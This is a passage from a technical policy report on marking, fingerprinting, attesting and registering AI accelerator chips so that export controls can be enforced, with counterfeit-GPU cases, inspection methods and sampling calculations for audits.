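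Lam presented written vias as a way to avoid the cost of fuses, which a factory blows electrically to store a number in a finished chip. Fuses need extra processing steps and a circuit to program them. Avoiding them may appeal to a company that makes cheap sensors, but NVIDIA has already paid for fuses because its GPUs use them to store keys. Written vias would add a second hidden number that also needs a working chip, or a laboratory, to read.

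Exposing wafers with electron beams has always been slow. eeNews Europe's *Dutch collaboration aims to bring secure ICs and support to market* attributes the industry's lack of interest in the method to its long exposure times, and says that one machine, the FLX-1200 from the Dutch company Mapper, processes a few wafers an hour. The French research organisation CEA used a prototype of that machine, with 66,738 beams (49 × 1,362), to give each chip its own code.

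Multibeam's throughput figure is much better. Lam said that a system with six modules could process 60 wafers an hour. If these were 300 mm wafers with about 60 Blackwell-sized dies on each, one system could number 3,600 dies an hour, enough for 1,800 GPUs at two dies each. The wafer rate is the vendor's own figure, from when the product was still in development, but even a tenth of it would be useful.

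The fineness of the circuits is a bigger obstacle. Lam said the technology worked best on manufacturing processes of 45 nanometres and above. The CEA prototype suited a 40-nanometre process and could be adapted for 28. TSMC makes Blackwell dies on a process it places in its 4-nanometre class. These names are no longer literal measurements, but the lowest vias in such a die are far smaller than anything in a 45-nanometre chip. The upper layers of wiring are much coarser, and Lam said the identifier could go in other layers, so this obstacle may be avoidable. TSMC would still have to add an unfamiliar machine to a finely tuned production line.

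In 2024, Multibeam launched a machine for mass production, and Semiconductor Digest listed chip identifiers among its uses, after rapid prototyping and advanced packaging. Multibeam announced that the first user, the American chip manufacturer SkyWater, planned to open the machine to initial customer designs in the last quarter of 2024. SkyWater's plant in Minnesota works with 200 mm wafers, whereas the most advanced chips are made on 300 mm ones. Multibeam raised another $31 million in July 2025. In Semiconductor Digest's *Multibeam Secures 31 Million in Series B Financing*, the investor from Lam Research talks about joining chips together for AI computing but doesn't mention numbering them. A year later, Multibeam announced that National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan had ordered its second-generation system for a semiconductor research college.

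In October 2025 a second American company, SecureFoundry, introduced a machine with 65,000 beams, based on an architecture "originally pioneered in Europe" (SecureFoundry, 2025). The number of beams and the European origin suggest that it descends from Mapper's design. SecureFoundry advertises die-level traceability for processes between 22 and 65 nanometres, and says that the machine patterned a full 100 mm wafer in 15 minutes. A 300 mm wafer has nine times the area, so at the same rate it would take two and a quarter hours. An identifier covers only a tiny part of each die, so writing only the identifiers could take much less time if the machine can skip the blank areas between them.

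None of these announcements describes a production AI accelerator with a number written by electron beam, or gives a cost per die. For now the technique is limited to prototypes, research and older manufacturing processes. It could be more useful for chips whose makers don't want to add fuses than for the accelerators that governments most want to track.

### Which method for which place

In the table, "in use" means that manufacturers already mark commercial products of the same general kind this way, though they may not put unique codes there on AI accelerators. The other entries are judgements based on the materials and the limits above.

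| Place | Dot peening | Laser | Electrochemical etching | Electron beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server chassis | Plausible if the metal is thick enough | In use | Plausible | Ruled out |
| Module board | Ruled out | In use, in the coating | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Metal lid | Plausible before assembly | In use | Plausible before assembly | Ruled out |
| Metal frame | Ruled out: too narrow | Plausible | Plausible before assembly | Ruled out |
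| Package base | Ruled out | In use | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Back of the die | Ruled out | In use | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Inside the die | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Plausible, but unproven on the most advanced processes |

Dot peening, the method most associated with aircraft engines, is nearly useless on an accelerator, but lasers can mark every external surface. A sensible arrangement would put one laser mark on the edge of the module board, where an inspector can scan it quickly, and another on the package base or the back of the die, to be checked only on the few modules the inspector chooses to open. The factory would record the two codes together, so a package from another board would show up as a mismatch.

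The marking itself should cost very little. On the Defense Department's figures, a $25,000 laser that marked 100,000 modules twice each would add 65 cents to the price of a module. A laser for bare silicon would cost more than one for simple metal parts, and the figures leave out the engineering needed to show that the mark is safe. That engineering may explain why military suppliers reported spending $30 to $50 a mark, though the laser accounts for little of it. If the mark went on the back of the die, the cost to watch would be that of good packages ruined by the laser. If a finished package is worth $20,000, cracking one in 10,000 would add an average of $2 per package, about three times the cost of the marking.

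## Checking that the silicon matches its mark

Even a perfect outer mark identifies only the part it is on. A code on a module board identifies the board, and a code in a lid identifies the lid. Neither is evidence about the die until somebody links the mark to one particular piece of silicon. For AI accelerators, it is still an open problem to make that link in a way an inspector can check outside a laboratory. The used market in gaming cards gives a good idea of what people do when there is no such link.

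### Fake RTX 4090s

The RTX 4090 is a $1,599 NVIDIA gaming card that some AI developers also want. Its die is called the AD102. The best cards of the previous generation used the GA102, which is pin-compatible with the AD102, so either chip fits the same solder joints, according to Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU*. The two are also hard to tell apart by size, since TweakTown's *There's a new GeForce RTX 4090 scam* gives their areas as 628 and 608 square millimetres.

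A forger therefore has to change little except the writing. TechSpot's *Incredibly detailed scam relabels RTX 3080 Tis* describes a card on which someone had polished the markings off a GA102 and laser-engraved the AD102's name. The card looked new and still had its protective film. A technician at the repair channel Northwestrepair became suspicious because the core's electrical resistance was so high that the core might as well have been missing. The technician then found a scrape on the board, a short circuit, and 256 MB memory chips where 2 GB chips belonged.

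Other technicians have caught fakes by comparing small details with a genuine card. Tom's Hardware's *Customer sends four RTX 4090s to a repair technician* describes a customer in China who paid $1,394 each for four cards, three of which had re-engraved older dies. The technician's best clue was a small square code on the package base, which sits in the very corner on a real RTX 4090 and slightly higher on the older cards. According to TechSpot's *Fake RTX 4090 graphics card looks real*, another forger filed down and re-engraved an RTX 3090's die in March 2025, but the capacitors around it were still in the RTX 3090's positions.

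A much better forgery reached Northwestrepair in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake* reports that the forger had shaved the core and every memory chip, then engraved them with the right part numbers and logos. The first clear sign of forgery was a single solder pad that looked wrong under a microscope. Capacitors on the package were also from the older generation, according to heise online's *Almost perfect forgery*. A cruder fake with a plastic "die" came to light in June. According to Tom's Hardware's *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die*, the die had a correct part number, a manufacturing date in 2030 and no square code, and felt unusually smooth.

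Most of these cards reached technicians because they didn't work. A forger who fitted a slower die that did work might escape notice for much longer, so repair shops are a poor guide to how common the fraud is. Their methods also mostly identify the model rather than the individual chip. If an owner substitutes a broken H200 for a missing one, checking the position of the capacitors won't reveal the swap.

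The most encouraging detail is that the forgers re-engraved the dies but generally left the package bases, with their codes, alone. This is presumably because replacing a base means detaching the die from it. None of these accounts mentions anyone scanning the code. If the code held a number from a register, scanning it could have shown that the package left the factory as an RTX 3090.

### The shell that stays behind

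These forgers wanted to sell poor silicon as good. Someone evading export controls would be more interested in moving the good silicon elsewhere and leaving a marked shell for the inspectors.

A trade already produces such shells. Tom's Hardware's *Used RTX 4090 from eBay shows up with no GPU chip* describes a card that looked fine from the outside but had no core or memory. The technician who opened it said his shop receives cards like this all the time. They mostly come from workshops in China that move the chips to boards with more memory. Zuhair's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4090 Gets Returned To a Seller* reports that a buyer removed the chips from an RTX 4090 and sent the rest back to the seller.

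Some of these workshops are factories. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* reports that one manager told the Financial Times he had been responsible for dismantling more than 4,000 NVIDIA gaming cards in December 2023, up from about 1,000 in November. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of GeForce RTX 5090 cards* describes a more automated line for a newer card, where robotic arms extract the chips and other machines place them on boards for server racks.

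Smugglers of data-centre modules have not needed to do any of this, because the modules unplug and it is easier to take the whole thing and leave a dummy. But if inspectors began to rely on a mark on the module board, a smuggler would have a reason to take only the working package and leave the marked board behind with a dead one soldered to it. An H200 package contains memory stacks as well as a processor, so it is probably easier to ruin than a gaming chip. Even so, a factory that moves thousands of chips a month could accept losing some packages while it learned.

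Someone who buys a fake RTX 4090 discovers the fraud and complains. But when an exporter removes a chip's silicon and leaves the shell in a data centre, both the exporter and the silicon's new owner want the shell to stay there, so inspectors can't wait for a complaint.

### Several parts under one mark

A match is harder to define for an accelerator package because its parts can have different histories. The compute dies and memory stacks in a Blackwell Ultra package, for example, may come from different wafers, factories and months. On a gaming card, where the memory chips are separate, a forger can easily put scrap memory beside a genuine die. Replacing a memory stack inside an accelerator package would be far harder, but O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* about attackers taking apart and reassembling the compute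 dies, the memory and the layer that connects them.

A single code on the package can therefore only point to a list of its parts. *Tracking and Traceability Session* (Ford, Diaconescu and colleagues, 2021) presents a scheme for an electronics standard, IPC-1783, that links the identifiers of wafers, chips, circuit boards and finished products in one tree. With such a list, an inspector who confirmed the identity of one die would have good reason to trust the rest of the list, as long as nobody had opened the package since the list was made.

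Software can at least check that both compute dies are present. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timed memory reads on a rented B200, an earlier Blackwell GPU with two dies. The timings split its 148 streaming multiprocessors (small processors) into two groups of 74. Reads within one die took 278 clock cycles, and reads to the other die took 308. The same test on an older V100, which has one undivided cache, showed no split.

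### X-rays and ultrasound

X-ray inspection doesn't require a working chip. The inspector takes the module out of the server, removes the cooler and puts the module in an X-ray cabinet like the ones electronics factories use to check solder joints. Metal absorbs far more X-rays than silicon, so the image shows the solder, the wiring and the arrangement of the package. The inspector then compares it with an image of a genuine module. The comparison would expose a shell with no package, and probably also a plastic die, which wouldn't have thousands of metal connections underneath.

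An acoustic microscope sends ultrasound into the part, usually through water, and records the echoes from boundaries between materials. It can find gaps in the glue under a lid, cracks in a die and layers that have separated, any of which might be a sign of age or of somebody having opened the package. Few owners would want an expensive module put in water for the test.

X-rays can damage chips at high doses. Draper, an engineering laboratory that developed an X-ray sensor for chips, says that appreciable degradation takes more than 10 kilorads and that a typical three-dimensional scan delivers about 20. A single flat image needs a much lower dose, so inspectors would have good reason to stick to those. Draper also says that a quarter of a millimetre of Kovar, a metal alloy common in electronics, would completely block the X-rays in its tests. A copper cold plate would be a serious obstacle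 to a similar machine.

Neither method can normally tell one H200 from another. The solder between the package and the board might identify an individual module, because it contains small bubbles whose pattern differs from joint to joint. If the factory kept an X-ray of each module, an inspector could compare it with a new one to detect a swapped package, since melting the solder to make the swap would rearrange the bubbles. This is speculative, and a manufacturer would have to test whether years of heating and cooling also change the pattern.

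### Comparing the mark with a number in the silicon

A module can pass a serial number check even after someone has replaced its silicon, because the serial number belongs to the board. The check compares the number that software reports when the module is running with the number on the outside. The board's part number is stored in a memory called the InfoROM, according to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, and the serial number is presumably there as well. If a workshop solders a different package to the board, the InfoROM stays in place, so the software may well still report the number on the outside.

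Comparing the silicon with its mark is useful only if the chip has a fused identity, which stays with the die. The factory would read this identity during the final test and record it in the register beside the code engraved on the package or board. Years later, an inspector would scan the code, start the module, read the fused identity and check that the two are recorded together in the register.

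This needs a working server with an operating system and NVIDIA's driver. If the server belongs to the person under inspection, they can alter the software to display any number. The inspector could bring a trusted server, but data-centre modules need a matching baseboard and a lot of power and cooling, so the server would be hard to carry.

### Attestation

Attestation removes the need to believe whatever the owner's software displays. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* states that every H100 has its own private key, burned into fuses during production, and that NVIDIA certifies the matching public key. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and NVIDIA, describe how the companies' services check a GPU's reply. With an extra step for the outer mark, an inspection would go like this:

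1. The inspector's computer sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The GPU measures its firmware and settings, then signs the measurements and the nonce with its key.
3. The driver on the server passes the signed report to a verification service.
4. The service checks the signature and certificates, confirms that nobody has revoked them, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.
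5. The service returns a signed result. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the nonce among its contents, so an old result won't do.
6. The inspector checks that the GPU's certificate is the one that the factory recorded for the outer mark.

Only the last step is missing today. According to the privacy notice in NVIDIA's *NRAS Introduction*, the company's verification service collects certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. NVIDIA could therefore link these certificates to its manufacturing records without adding anything to the silicon.

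The GPU has to be running, because its evidence comes through a driver on the same server, as Intel explains. It also has to be fairly new, because NVIDIA introduced the necessary root of trust on the die with Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200. The A100s in the Houston case belong to the previous generation, so agents couldn't have checked them this way.

A valid reply proves that some chip with the right key signed the nonce, but not that the chip is in the module on the table. A dishonest server could forward the nonce to a GPU in another country and display the answer. Timing the reply can help detect forwarding. An inspector who is present can also disconnect the network, or remove the module and see which identity disappears.

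According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, attestation now also covers network cards and the switch chips that connect GPUs, so an inspector could confirm more of a server's contents than its accelerators. But outsiders have found GPU attestation hard to study because NVIDIA hasn't published full specifications. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how it works from scattered sources. Two governments that distrusted each other would probably want fuller specifications before relying on it.

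### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

Attackers with physical access might extract a chip's key, so Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, looked for an identity that the manufacturer doesn't store anywhere. They used physical fingerprints, which depend on manufacturing variation. *CPU-Auth* (2026) requires a fingerprint to vary enough to distinguish the devices being compared and to be stable enough to give the same result later under different conditions.

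Some fingerprints identify a chip's model but not the individual chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses tiny rounding differences in arithmetic, which are the same on every GPU of one model but differ between models. These differences would help to detect an RTX 3090 marked as an RTX 4090, but they couldn't distinguish the H200 on an inspector's list from any other H200.

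Tee and Happel's method does try to identify individuals. It makes the GPU's streaming multiprocessors race one another. In each round, every multiprocessor waits for a short pseudorandom delay and then takes the next number from a shared counter. Which one gets there first depends partly on small physical differences in the chip. The program repeats the race over many rounds and joins the numbers into one long list *x*, which is the fingerprint. The distance between two fingerprints is the sum of the differences at each position:

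*D*(*x*, *y*) = Σ |*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*|.

A starting number, or seed, sets the delays. If every inspection used the same seed, the owner could save the fingerprint from the first one and replay it at every later one. A new seed makes the GPU run a new race. Tee and Happel confirmed on 8 GPUs and 16 seeds that different seeds give clearly different fingerprints.

They rented 24 H200s from a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times on each for each of two seeds, making 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. For every GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the factory's record and two as a later inspection, then assigned each inspection run to the GPU with the closest recorded fingerprint. This identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5). When they used the better match from a pair of runs, accuracy rose to 100 per cent (98.5 to 100).

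Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, used a different property, the time each of an L40's 142 multiprocessors takes to read from the large cache they share. This time varies between multiprocessors, mostly because of where they sit on the die. On one L40 it ranged from about 222 to 339 clock cycles. A second L40 had almost the same average, 277.8 cycles against 277.5, but a different pattern of times across its multiprocessors. The correlation between the two patterns was only 0.63, and after correcting for the averages, the differences had a standard deviation of 12.4 cycles, while the measurement noise was under 0.01. A classifier told the two L40s apart every time.

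The map barely changed during an hour at full load. But a model trained to recognise individual multiprocessors on an idle L40 was right only 8.5 per cent of the time on the same GPU under load. After training under load, it was right 91.4 per cent of the time. A factory and an inspector would therefore have to agree on how heavily to load the GPU when they measure it.

### What 24 H200s and two L40s can show

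The L40 study includes thousands of measurements but only one pair of L40s. One pair is enough to show that two GPUs of the same model can differ, but it gives almost no information about how often two of them look alike. If 95 per cent of all pairs were indistinguishable, a pair picked at random would still have a one in twenty chance of differing. Alpay and Başaran acknowledge that two devices can't show the distribution across many dies.

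Two L40s may also have similar maps because NVIDIA disabled the same multiprocessors in both. The L40's die has 144 multiprocessors, of which NVIDIA disables two. Alpay and Başaran suggest that the choice of pair, together with manufacturing variation, explains why the maps differ. There are at most 10,296 possible pairs, and fewer if NVIDIA disables neighbours together. Even if all 10,296 were equally likely, a group of about 120 L40s would have a 50% chance of containing two with the same pair disabled. Manufacturing variation alone would then have to distinguish their maps.

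Twenty-four H200s form 276 pairs. If the method confused none of them, a standard rule of thumb puts the true rate of confusable pairs below three divided by 276, or about 1.1 per cent. That limit is optimistic, because the pairs reuse the same 24 GPUs. At a rate of 1.1 per cent, an unknown GPU would still have about 110 lookalikes in a register of 10,000, far too many to identify it. To get the chance of one or more lookalikes below 1 per cent, the rate would have to be under one in a million. Showing that by the same rule would take about 2,450 GPUs with no confusable pairs.

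An outer mark makes the problem far easier, which is one of the better arguments for using a mark and a fingerprint together. The inspector scans the mark, looks up the fingerprint recorded for that one GPU and checks only whether it matches. If only 1.1 per cent of substitutes would pass by luck, a smuggler with hundreds of them would almost certainly have some detected.

Genuine GPUs that fail the test are a bigger worry. The paired result of 100 per cent is compatible with an error rate of 1.5 per cent, or 150 errors at a site with 10,000 GPUs. Inspectors could repeat failed checks, since each run takes three seconds, but repetition won't help if a fingerprint has changed permanently. Tee and Happel say the effects of transport, power cycles, temperature and the rest of a GPU's life still need to be tested. A good next experiment would be to move the same H200 between two servers to see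 whether some of the pattern comes from the server.

Alpay and Alpay tested stability for somewhat longer, measuring an RTX 5090 for six hours at full load. The median variation in its timing was 0.09 cycles. They also distinguished the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100 per cent accuracy, but this result is less informative because the two are different products with different numbers of multiprocessors. They say it doesn't establish that the method can separate two GPUs of the same model.

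Recording a fingerprint also takes factory time. If each inspection uses up one seed and the factory records eight runs per seed, preparing for five annual inspections takes under two minutes per GPU, which a chip maker might accept. Preparing for daily remote checks over five years would take nearly twelve hours per GPU, and a chip maker would certainly object to that.

No fingerprint helps when an owner cuts the power or refuses to run the program. A subtler way to cheat is to predict the answer with a simulation of the chip. Tee and Happel regard this as a hard problem that needs repeated attempts to break the system, and they suggest keeping several different tests in reserve.

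### Photographs of the surface

A camera can record a part's fingerprint without the part being powered. In a presentation, Ford and colleagues describe one such system, FeaturePrint, made by the company Alitheon. A camera station at the factory photographs the part, and software turns fine details of its surface into a digital record. Another station later photographs the part again, finds the matching record and retrieves the part's serial number and history. One of the presenters works for Alitheon, and the presentation gives no error rates.

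The photograph should show the back of the die, on chips that leave it exposed. The texture there is part of the silicon, so a match would tie the record to that particular die, whereas a photograph of the lid would identify only the lid. The photograph could also include an engraved code. A forger can copy the code's pattern of light and dark cells, but would struggle to reproduce the irregular edges that the laser left around each cell. Polishing the die to re-engrave it would destroy the old texture, so the die would no longer match any record.

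The inspector has to remove the cooler and clean off the thermal paste, so this check also takes perhaps 20 minutes per module. Cleaning might scratch the silicon, and years under hot paste might stain it. A manufacturer could find out by photographing a few hundred dies, running them for a year and photographing them again. Until someone does this, surface records are promising but unproven for accelerators.

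### Seals and enclosures

A manufacturer can try to keep anyone from reaching the silicon instead of checking it each time. O'Gara and colleagues define several kinds of protection. A tamper-proof design would make interference impossible for any relevant attacker, which is hard to guarantee. A tamper-resistant design only makes interference too expensive for some attackers. A tamper-evident design lets an inspector notice interference quickly and cheaply but doesn't prevent it, and a tamper-respondent design reacts to interference, for example by erasing its keys.

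The simplest version is a numbered seal across the screws that hold the cooler on. The factory records the seal's number beside the module's code, and the inspector checks that the seal is intact, which requires no power. But relabellers in New Jersey taped over the anti-tampering tape on their boxes, and a seal that anyone can buy and number gives little protection against someone who has time to replace it.

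More elaborate enclosures contain a mesh of fine wires that detects cutting, or a radio that detects changes in how waves bounce around inside. Both need power, so they need a battery during shipping. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a way to bind the contents to the enclosure without a battery. The enclosure has a physical fingerprint, which the device measures when it starts and uses to derive an encryption key. If anyone has cut the enclosure while the power was off, the measurement changes and the key no longer works.

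Heat is the main engineering difficulty. An accelerator gives off hundreds of watts, and its enclosure has to release that heat while keeping tools out. Technicians also need to replace faulty parts. False alarms are another problem. Even if each enclosure averaged only one a century, a site with 10,000 enclosures would have about two a week, and a false alarm that erased a GPU's keys could interrupt a large training run. A seal that only shows evidence of opening would cause much less trouble.

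### Parts that work only together

O'Gara and colleagues mention component pairing as a way to counter reassembly. The parts of a device compare identifiers when it starts, and the device won't run if the combination is wrong. For an accelerator, the factory would store the board's identity in the package and the package's identity on the board. The package would then no longer work if someone moved it to a new board.

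The check runs when the new owner powers on the silicon, so it needs no inspector. This makes it less profitable to remove the silicon and leave the shell behind. The check does not expose the shell, which still has a genuine mark and may look like a broken module.

Someone who moves the package could also move the board's identity chip or alter the firmware that makes the comparison. Pairing would work best if the identity chip held a secret key and the die did the checking. Pairing would mainly burden honest repairers, who sometimes need to put a good package on a new board. The manufacturer would have to authorise each new pair, which would give it a good deal of control over the repair market, and its customers might welcome that less than it would.

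### DARPA's attempt to put a tiny chip in every package

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has already tried to solve much of this problem. In February 2014 it announced SHIELD, a programme to catch counterfeit electronic parts (DARPA, 2014). The programme called for a "dielet", a chip 0.1 mm square that would sit inside another chip's package and authenticate that chip.

The finished dielet design had 100,000 transistors, according to AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*. To check a chip, the inspector holds a wand connected to a smartphone close to the package. Radio waves from the wand power the dielet, which sends its identity to a server. The server returns a challenge that only the genuine dielet should be able to answer. The host chip can stay switched off throughout.

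DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* describes sensors that record attempts to unsolder, open or image the package even when the dielet has no power. The dielet is also designed to break if someone tries to remove it. This matters because the dielet identifies only itself, so its link to the host chip is reliable only if nobody can move it to another package. Similarly, a mark on the package base is a reliable guide to the dies inside only if nobody can move them.

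SRI International put a dielet in the package of a commercial Xilinx chip. Serge Leef, who managed the programme, told AFCEA that the teams had demonstrated the concept at technology readiness level 6 (a working prototype in realistic conditions) and that a dielet cost less than a penny. He was looking for partners to develop it further. DARPA now lists the programme as complete and names no resulting product on the programme's page.

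The economics look better for accelerators than for the cheap components that SHIELD was meant to protect. A factory could spend $10 per package instead of a penny and barely change the total cost. The wand would have to work near a large metal cooler, which interferes with radio signals, and the packaging company would have to place the dielet where it would survive the heat. If those problems can be solved, something like SHIELD would give a customs officer an identifier that is hard to copy and doesn't require a running server.

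### Whether a chip with its own key needs an outer mark

The engraved code is mostly redundant when a server is running and its owner cooperates. An H200 can already prove its identity with a key that is far harder to copy than a Data Matrix, so signed replies from a server's eight GPUs identify them better than their engravings do. The mark might even do harm if inspectors came to trust it.

Defenders of the mark answer that many accelerators are boxed, unpowered, broken, or held by someone who won't cooperate. The strength of that answer depends partly on what each check requires. The ratings below are judgements and assume a data-centre module whose package has no lid.

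| Check | Chip must run | Cooler must come off | Separates two units of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engraved code on the board | No | No | Yes, until someone copies it |
| X-ray or ultrasound | No | Usually | No, except perhaps by solder bubbles |
| Fused identity read through the driver | Yes | No | Yes, if the software is honest |
| Attestation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Timing fingerprint | Yes | No | Yes, in small trials |
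| Photograph of the die | No | Yes | Probably |
| SHIELD-style dielet | No | Perhaps | Yes |

The case for a mark is strongest for boxed goods, because a customs officer can scan the edge of a board in seconds but can't easily get an attestation. A scan would be enough to stop a shipment of real GPUs under a false name, such as the SANDKYAN boards. It wouldn't be enough to detect a crate of dummies with copied codes, but smugglers rarely try to get dummies through customs.

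The case for a mark is weaker for spare modules on a data-centre shelf, because the inspector can ask a technician to plug some of them in. The mark mainly saves time there, though it also lets the inspector choose which modules to test and makes it harder for the owner to present the same working module twice.

An outer identifier is most needed on broken accelerators, because many can no longer produce a cryptographic signature. But a plain mark is also least convincing there, because it could be moved to a different chip. If one GPU in twenty fails each year, a site with 10,000 will collect 500 dead ones annually. An owner who had sold 500 working GPUs could engrave their codes on this scrap and report them as failures. To catch this, an inspector would have to compare a photograph of the die with the factory's record, or owners would have to return dead modules to the manufacturer for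 examination. In both cases, the engraving would identify the record to check, and the photograph or examination would show whether the chip matched it.

An owner who refuses to switch on a server may also refuse to open it, though investigators can learn something from the refusal. The mark becomes useful once they have seized the hardware and no longer need the owner's help. They could then set up a server and test everything, but the 23 baseboards that stayed unidentified for six months suggest that this doesn't always happen quickly.

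The sceptic also leaves out older hardware. NVIDIA can't add a fused key to an A100 that left the factory in 2021, but a technician could engrave a code on its board and photograph its die. The record would begin on that day and be only as reliable as the technician's initial check that the board held the right silicon.

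## Keeping the register and inspecting against it

A permanent mark helps find a missing accelerator only if somebody has recorded who should have it and where. On 3 December 2026, US senators asked NVIDIA's Jensen Huang how many of the company's GPUs had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that allegedly diverted some to China. They didn't get a number, according to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The research group Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting suggesting that Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. With a good register, an official could have listed the GPUs that should be in those data centres, and inspectors could have looked for them.

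### Who confirms each entry

Most people who enter data in a register have some stake in what it shows. The table gives one sensible way to divide the work.

| Event | What to record | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Codes on the board and package, fused identity of each die, model, date | The maker, with a matching count from the packaging factory |
| Sale | Seller, buyer, date, declared site | Seller and buyer, separately |
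| Repair | Fault, workshop, dates out and back | Owner and workshop |
| Part replacement | Codes of the old and new parts, and where the old part went | An authorised workshop, then the maker when the old part arrives |
| Loss or theft | Date, place, police report | Nobody can, so the entry stays open |
| Destruction | Codes, method, photographs of the dies | The maker or an independent witness |

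If sellers alone reported sales, a dishonest seller could clear its account by naming a buyer who had never heard of it. Asking the buyer to confirm the sale prevents this but doesn't help when the buyer is part of the scheme. Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, could truthfully have confirmed that it received the servers. The problem was the next transfer, which nobody would have entered in the register.

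An honest buyer also needs something to check before confirming. A signed reply from each GPU would be the best evidence, but a distributor that holds sealed crates for a week won't plug in thousands of modules. It could instead open a few crates, scan the codes on the board edges and compare them with the paperwork.

Losses are harder to verify, because an owner can't prove that forty modules vanished from a truck. The register should keep those modules on the owner's account and mark them as missing. This places little burden on an honest owner, and anyone who later scans one of the modules will get an alert. Few companies are careless with hardware this expensive, so an owner who reports many losses should expect an inspection.

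Destruction is easier to fake, because someone can copy a chip's code onto a dead module and present that module instead. The witness should therefore compare the die with the factory's record before anyone crushes the module.

### When a module gets a new package

Suppose a module leaves the factory with board M-17 and package P-40. Two years later the package fails, and a workshop solders package P-93 to the same board. The engraving on the board still correctly reads M-17, because it identifies only the board. If the register held only one identifier for each module, it would show no change, and the records would no longer account for P-40 even though no one had made a false entry.

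The register should therefore list boards and packages as separate items and record which package is on which board, much as the Defense Department's registry records which item contains which component. The workshop would end the link between M-17 and P-40, start one between M-17 and P-93, and list P-40 as removed. P-40 would stay on the owner's account until the maker got it back or a witness saw it destroyed. Nobody would need to engrave the board again, so the workshop would not need equipment that could also engrave false codes.

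Officials who enforce export controls mainly want to count packages, because the packages do the computing. Spare parts are a possible loophole, since an owner could report 100 working packages as failed, receive 100 replacements and end up with 200. The maker can prevent this by sending a new package only when the old one comes back, and by testing the returned packages. The same rule works for modules if the maker replaces them whole instead of repairing them.

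### National and international registers

One proposal would have an international non-profit body keep the register. Makers would report every new chip, buyers and sellers would report transfers within about a week, and cloud companies would report rentals. The register would be public by default. Makers would also pay a deposit on each chip of perhaps 5 per cent of its price, which the body would return to the registered owner in five yearly instalments. For a $40,000 chip, that is $2,000, or $400 a year. Losing the deposit would not deter a smuggler, but an unclaimed instalment would be a low-cost warning that the registered owner might no longer have the chip.

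Before the 2024 US election, Convergence Analysis, a research group, proposed a national version run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Registering new chips looked easy because NVIDIA and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips, so BIS would deal with only two or three companies. Tracking resales looked much harder. The United States had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. It could extend its foreign direct product rules, which apply American export controls to some goods made abroad, and cut off companies that refused to report. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to that much American surveillance.

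CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, was more optimistic, arguing that BIS could use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. Even if CNAS is right about the law, a smuggler who lies about the destination won't send the notice either. The requirement would still help, because an honest reseller's notice would show where the chips went before the records stopped.

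*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global register for a more ambitious purpose, letting governments halt very large AI training runs. It combines the register with a chain of custody (an unbroken record of who held each chip), identity checks on buyers and location checks after the sale. The paper compares this system to taxation, where a tax code sets the rules, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors look for cheating afterwards. Without inspections, the register would depend on honest reporting.

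Some checks on a register don't require a visit. Ansari rates coarse monitoring of a site's electricity use as possible with current technology. If an operator claims to be running 10,000 GPUs at a data centre that uses only as much power as an office block, the claim is probably false. This check wouldn't have worked on Company-1's warehouses, where nobody expected the servers to be switched on.

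A US register is the more achievable of these designs, because American companies sell most of the chips and BIS already licenses many of the exports. McGuire reports that in November 2026 BIS began to require licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Exporters will therefore have to give BIS more of the information that a register needs. But China would be unlikely to accept an American database as the basis for a treaty.

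### Finding replicas among 2,107 servers

The August 2025 audit in the Super Micro case covered 2,107 units, by the alleged fixer's own count. Suppose inspectors return to a site of that size, choose servers at random and test each one well enough to recognise a replica. If *K* of the *N* servers are replicas, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none of them is

C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

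where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This is the hypergeometric formula, which allows for the fact that inspectors don't test the same server twice. The table gives the smallest sample with at least a 95 per cent chance of including a replica.

| Replicas among 2,107 servers | Servers to test |
|---|---|
| All of them | 1 |
| 1,053 (half) | 5 |
| 300 | 20 |
| 105 (5 per cent) | 58 |
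| 21 (1 per cent) | 279 |
| 1 | 2,002 |

A simpler formula, (1 − *K*/*N*)ⁿ, treats every draw as independent and gives sample sizes of 59 and 299 for the 5 and 1 per cent cases. The difference is small unless the sample is a large share of the chips at the site.

Inspectors can therefore detect a large fraud with few tests. Gerut reported "hundreds" of dummies at the August audit, and if there were 300, twenty proper tests would probably have been enough. An operator who replaces only a few servers is much harder to catch, but also diverts much less.

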